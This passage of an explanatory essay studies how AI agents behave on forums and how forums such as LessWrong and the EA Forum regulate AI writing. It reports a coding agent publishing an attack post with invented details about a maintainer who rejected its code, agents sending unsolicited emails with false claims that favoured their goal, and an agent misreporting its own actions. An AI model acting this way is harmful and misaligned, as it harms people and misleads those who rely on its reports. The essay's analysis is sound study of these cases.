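Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents can act at irregular intervals without a person prompting each action. Of the 100 busiest agents still active near the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing because they worked in bursts, but they acted far too quickly for a person to have prompted each action. One performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart.

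Ning Li acknowledges that there were no posts of known origin to test the method on, and that a careful owner could imitate a heartbeat. The study's other measures agree only weakly with the timing. For example, the timing groups explain about 3% of the variation in how promotional or scripted an agent's posts seemed.

Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Ning Li's data, nearly all on one day and often within seconds of each other on the same post, which suggests a single operator. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots came from people marketing products or showed posts that had never existed. These findings are a good reason not to treat the viral stories as evidence of what AIs want. But several of Szeider's agents wrote about consciousness in the laboratory with no assigned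 topic, so human prompting may not explain all such posts.

### Curiosity and sociability, or instruction and imitation

If the agents were mostly following instructions, changing the instructions should change what they do. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's files to find six changes to the instructions and compared the site before and after each. The clearest case came around March 1, when a new checklist included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Posts per day fell by 48%. An agent that badly wanted an audience could have found another reason to post, so much of the posting probably had little cause other than the schedule.

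The same checklist made answering replies to one's own posts the top priority, with no visible effect. Agents took part in 13.1% of the threads on their own posts before the change and 12.7% in the four days after it. The checklist also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice but carry out explicit steps. Their figures support this for posting less, but hardly at all for replying or upvoting.

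On February 8, Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of actions fell by 88%. The drop shows how strongly rules can affect agents' behavior, but it reveals nothing about their motives, because an agent that reaches a limit has to stop even if it wants to continue.

Some habits persisted through all six changes, including an agreeable tone and similar self-descriptions. Owners' profiles on X often had words like "founder" and "crypto", while their agents' profiles had phrases like "AI assistant" and "here to help". The agents kept the helpful character they had learned in training instead of adopting their owners' identities, as the persona selection model would predict. But none of the changes involved telling agents to adopt a different character, so we don't know how firmly they would have kept this one.

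The agents showed little sign of curiosity, even in the sense of seeking information. They asked questions but rarely returned to their posts to discuss the answers. Of 971,325 links on the site, only 290 led to Wikipedia.

The records would also have missed much of the agents' curiosity, if they had any. They include posts, comments and votes, but not reading, so an agent that only read threads would not appear in them. An agent could also have read the replies to its own post without responding. The checklist didn't mention replies until March, and Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents had no lasting memory between visits, so an agent might not have known that it had asked anything. Moltbook could learn more by recording which threads agents open when the checklist doesn't require it.

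Agents paid some attention to each other, since they commented far more than they posted and sometimes objected to what others did. There is less evidence that they wanted company, which should lead an agent to seek out particular partners or return to them. The agents mostly responded to whatever appeared in their feed. Ning Li found that 86% of first contacts happened when an agent commented on a new post with few votes, and only 0.8% happened when an agent mentioned another by name.

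It is even harder to tell from their posts whether the agents cared about anyone. One agent asked for upvotes so that its owner could find a girlfriend, and proposed to pay for this with fees from a token called CUPIDO. The agent may have been trying to help, its owner may have thought the post was funny, or someone may have wanted to sell the token.

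## Observations of AI agents in communities built for people

When an agent posts where people talk, people reply, complain, and sometimes find out who set it up. As a result, the record of its owner's instructions is often better than it is for agents on Moltbook, which mostly didn't post among people, but much of it comes from the owner.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had been experimenting on members without telling them. Over about four months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second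 model to infer the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were answering from that person's earlier posts, and tailored the comment to match.

In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They decided not to publish after the complaints. The experiment suggests that a language model can be very good at persuading people, which is one thing an agent might want to do on a forum. It gives no evidence that a model would want to do this, because the researchers set that goal and reviewed each comment before posting it.

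### An attack on a maintainer

A coding agent called MJ Rathbun had much more freedom. In February 2026 it proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs, downloaded about 130 million times a month. It was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work that suits newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires contributions to involve a human who understands the change.

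The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the internet for his personal information, and presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of prejudice and of fearing that AI would make him worthless. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

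The agent's owner came forward anonymously about a week later. The owner had set it up with OpenClaw, the program that many Moltbook agents use, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The owner also told it to blog about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted.

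The agent also had a personality file that described it as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions, push back, and not let humans or AI intimidate it. Another instruction was not to be an asshole. Shambaugh points out that the file is tame and contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the post without its owner's direction or approval at 75%. He gives 20% to the owner having directed or approved it, and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is that the agent worked on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours in. A person couldn't have typed all that, but as with the timing of posts on Moltbook, this doesn't rule out a single message from the owner, and there is no public log of the owner's messages.

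Even if Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, it leaves the agent's motive open. The agent may have wanted its code accepted and tried to shame him into accepting it. It may have been playing the combative character in its file, on the blog its owner had told it to keep. Or it may have continued a pattern from the many online posts by programmers who feel wronged by a project. The apology doesn't help much in distinguishing these motives. An agent that wanted its code accepted might apologise once the attack had backfired, but this one may also have apologised because its owner had told it to "act more professional".

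The agent may have written part of its own character. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the owner doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on. If it added the line itself, this would be a small example of an AI changing its goals through what it writes and reads, a process Mallen thinks the behavioral selection model leaves out. A dated history of the file would show who added the line. Researchers could also test the line's effect by giving several models the file with and without it, having a maintainer reject their code, and comparing how often they retaliate.

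### Emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project by AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do. It gives agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them a new goal every week or so.

On 22 December 2025, an organiser asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes the organiser's message and a Claude model's summary of the week, which may contain errors. According to that summary, the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails, mostly to programmers and teachers who hadn't asked for them. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, but the summary mentions only one confirmed warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business.

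Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people wasn't kindness. The organiser banned unsolicited email, and then comments and code contributions on GitHub. The agents stopped and wrote a guide to kindness based on consent.

The agents' records suggest that they were mainly trying to raise a number, although the summary concludes that they "genuinely wanted to be kind". In a log that Willison reproduced, one agent prepares an email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, as "Act #3". It plans to verify the act by checking that its Sent folder has gone from 58 messages to 59. An agent that cared how people felt would have learned more from the replies, and one that wanted company might have written back to the few people who answered instead of finding new addresses. The assigned goal is enough to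 explain what the agents did, though they may also have had some motive to be kind and misjudged what people would welcome.

They had sent similar emails that autumn for other goals. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the Claude agents attempted about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. One goal was to reduce global poverty, for which they built a tool to check who qualifies for benefits. The other was to create a popular puzzle game. According to AI Digest, they turned to email for the poverty goal after their Reddit campaign was blocked. This suggests that they saw Reddit as a way to reach people and did not particularly want to join its discussions.

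Most of these emails contained false claims. When the charity Heifer International turned the benefits tool down, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 also received a rejection and recorded it correctly, but soon told other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning, but the errors consistently favoured the goal, so they don't look like random mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, and they were truthful.

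Another goal was to start a blog and "join the blogosphere". All ten agents then in the Village started one in November 2025, but ten days later OpenAI's three models had stopped publishing. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 kept answering its readers. When a stranger sent it a line of poetry and said it was vital to remember, the agent saved the line in its memory under the heading "CRITICAL". Davis asked whether its training to follow instructions made it gullible, and the agent wrote a post on the subject. An agent that treats any message as a request would answer everyone, and this explains the saved line better than enjoyment of the attention does.

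A newer experiment had an AI manage a café. An account quoted by Willison describes how it applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, including a sketch of a street it had never seen, and sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it made mistakes. It sent these messages to run the café. The evaluation group METR likewise found in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had used a shared message board to pursue a task, which is evidence that agents will communicate as a means to other goals.

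### What these cases leave out

In all these cases, a person chose the agent's goal. None of the agents is known to have come across a forum, considered doing something else, and joined because it wanted to talk. The cases therefore can't show whether an agent acting on its own motives would join a forum to talk.

The Village comes closest to testing this, because every few weeks its agents can choose their own goals. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that their choices have ranged from philosophical conversations with humans to a program that fetches NASA's picture of the day. The conversations could reflect an interest in people, but the agents had to choose something, and the project had repeatedly sent them out to deal with the public. Szeider's agents also drifted into philosophy when they had little else to do. It would be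 stronger evidence of interest in people if an agent kept returning to the same person after the period for its chosen goal had ended.

The Village also sends an automatic reminder to agents that stop working, which discourages silence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote there that "the hardest skill for an agent is stopping", because its design rewards activity and the easiest thing is to keep posting. This plausibly explains why agents post so much, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as the whistleblowing experiment with Kimi K2.5 showed.

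We also know about most of these agents because they annoyed someone. An agent that read a forum for months, or asked one sensible question and left, would probably go unnoticed. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often agents are hostile, needy or indifferent.

### What forums allow

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, adopted a policy on AI writing in 2025. Members could use AI to help them write if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They could also include raw AI text in a labelled section that readers had to click to open.

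Under the policy, an AI agent could write and submit a post only if a human had put substantial thought into the post and vouched for it. The one exception was that an agent could post alone if it had information that wasn't widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applied even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The exception was more likely to apply if the agent was the only copy, was at least as capable as the best systems experts knew of, and wasn't publicly known to exist.

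One reader asked why the exception covered only benefits to humanity, when an AI might know something important about the welfare of AIs. Another pointed out that developers might block their agents from reading a page that encourages them to reveal secrets.

LessWrong revised its general rules on AI text in 2026. The old policy told people to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice amounted to a ban that moderators enforced unevenly. Members may now publish as much AI text as they like if they put it in a block labelled with the model's name. They must also label human writing that an AI has substantially edited, but not light corrections, code, or a person's own account of research they did with AI. Software rejects posts with too much unlabelled AI text.

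The exception for agents still applies, since the section on AI agents is unchanged according to a note on the 2025 policy, but it may be hard to use. LessWrong warns that it is unlikely to approve a new member's post that consists mostly of AI blocks, and an agent with an urgent secret would probably be a new member. The rules don't cover how moderators would recognise the exceptional post.

The EA Forum (2026), where people discuss how to do the most good, leaves more of the decision to readers. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed help that didn't matter, while others published barely edited AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since July 2026, detection software has labelled some posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled. They can also make low-quality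 posts less visible, and they treat it as spam when someone tries to build a reputation by having an AI write thoughtful replies to popular posts.

Both forums use labels to show readers where the words came from, but LessWrong's are more specific. Its blocks show which passages a model wrote, so readers can treat the rest as the author's own. The EA Forum's label gives only a rough proportion, so a reader of a "partly AI-written" post can't tell whether the AI wrote the summary or the story about the author's childhood. Some software projects have rules like LessWrong's. For example, the web-platform-tests *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* requires contributors to label AI text in discussions and keep it out of the main text.

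### Whether anyone stands behind the words

LessWrong's revision draws on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by a member called TsviBT. Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so readers depend on the person who wrote it. They can ask why the writer believes a claim, trace it back to whoever first made it, and trust the writer less if it turns out to be false. TsviBT argues that a language model's text has no thinker behind it who can answer questions about its claims or be held accountable for them. In this view, if a model writes "I was surprised by the result", there is no surprised person who can explain what they had expected.

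One agent misread a rejection as Heifer's approval of the tool, and several agents repeated the mistake, which made the approval seem confirmed. A charity that received one of the Heifer emails might have taken that approval as a reason to try the tool. Sonnet 4.5 also told a games reviewer that it had followed his channel "for years".

The claim that no thinker is involved is the most disputed part of the argument. Commenters objected that models can investigate a question, correct themselves and look for new information. TsviBT accepts that models have some of the mental states behind ordinary language and factual knowledge, but not that they have the deeper processes that produce new concepts. LessWrong doesn't need to settle this, because its moderators' argument requires only that someone other than the named author produced the text. If a reader asks the named author why they are so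 confident about a sentence, the author may have to admit that they aren't.

As one commenter observed, that weaker argument would apply equally to a human ghostwriter. It is a good reason not to publish a model's words as your own, but it isn't an objection to an agent that posts under its own name. The question for such an agent is whether its own reports can count as testimony.

Some AI agents can probably give testimony. A LessWrong member gave the example of Claude reciting its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Claude has access to the prompt and the reader doesn't, so its answer resembles a witness's report. The member added that Claude's description of how a moral dilemma feels might also be a kind of testimony, whether or not it is true. A moderator replied that the site's policy doesn't settle whether AI text can be testimony, only that it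 isn't the testimony of the human who publishes it.

An AI agent can misreport events even when it has access to the facts. Opus 4.5 answered Davis's comment but later told its readers that it had only imagined doing so. Sonnet 4.5 had looked for the comment on the wrong blog and reported that it didn't exist, and Opus believed this over its own record. An agent with a better memory might have reported the same events accurately.

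Others argue that good content should be enough, whoever wrote it. One LessWrong member asked whether the forum would also ban useful ideas from extraterrestrials. Whether authorship matters depends on whether readers can check the content themselves or have to trust the writer. A commenter on TsviBT's essay compares a number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, which anyone can check, with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of war crimes. The number is just as valuable if an AI found it, but the accounts are worthless as evidence if an AI made them up. The Zurich comments were more like the accounts. An argument about policing might be sound whoever wrote it, but people may have given it more weight because they believed the writer was Black.

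Even claims that readers can check take time to check. In 2025 LessWrong's moderators were getting four or five AI-written submissions a day, which they considered much worse than the human ones. Better models could remove this practical objection, but the objection to invented experience would remain however well the models wrote.

Another LessWrong member proposed giving models their own accounts, so that they could gain or lose standing through what they write. Readers could then ask follow-up questions and remember who had misled them. But an account would discipline an agent only if it cared about its standing and couldn't start again under another name. Shambaugh notes that the agent that attacked him could be edited or copied without limit. He wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners, which would put the owners' reputations at risk even if the agents had none to lose.

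An agent that used LessWrong's exception would have no human to vouch for it, so readers would have to check its information themselves. They would also have to be careful about inferring its motive, because the policy addresses AI agents directly, and one as obliging as Opus 4.5 might post just because it had read the invitation. If an agent posted against its owner's clear instructions, and expected to be shut down for it, that would be much better evidence that it wanted people to know.
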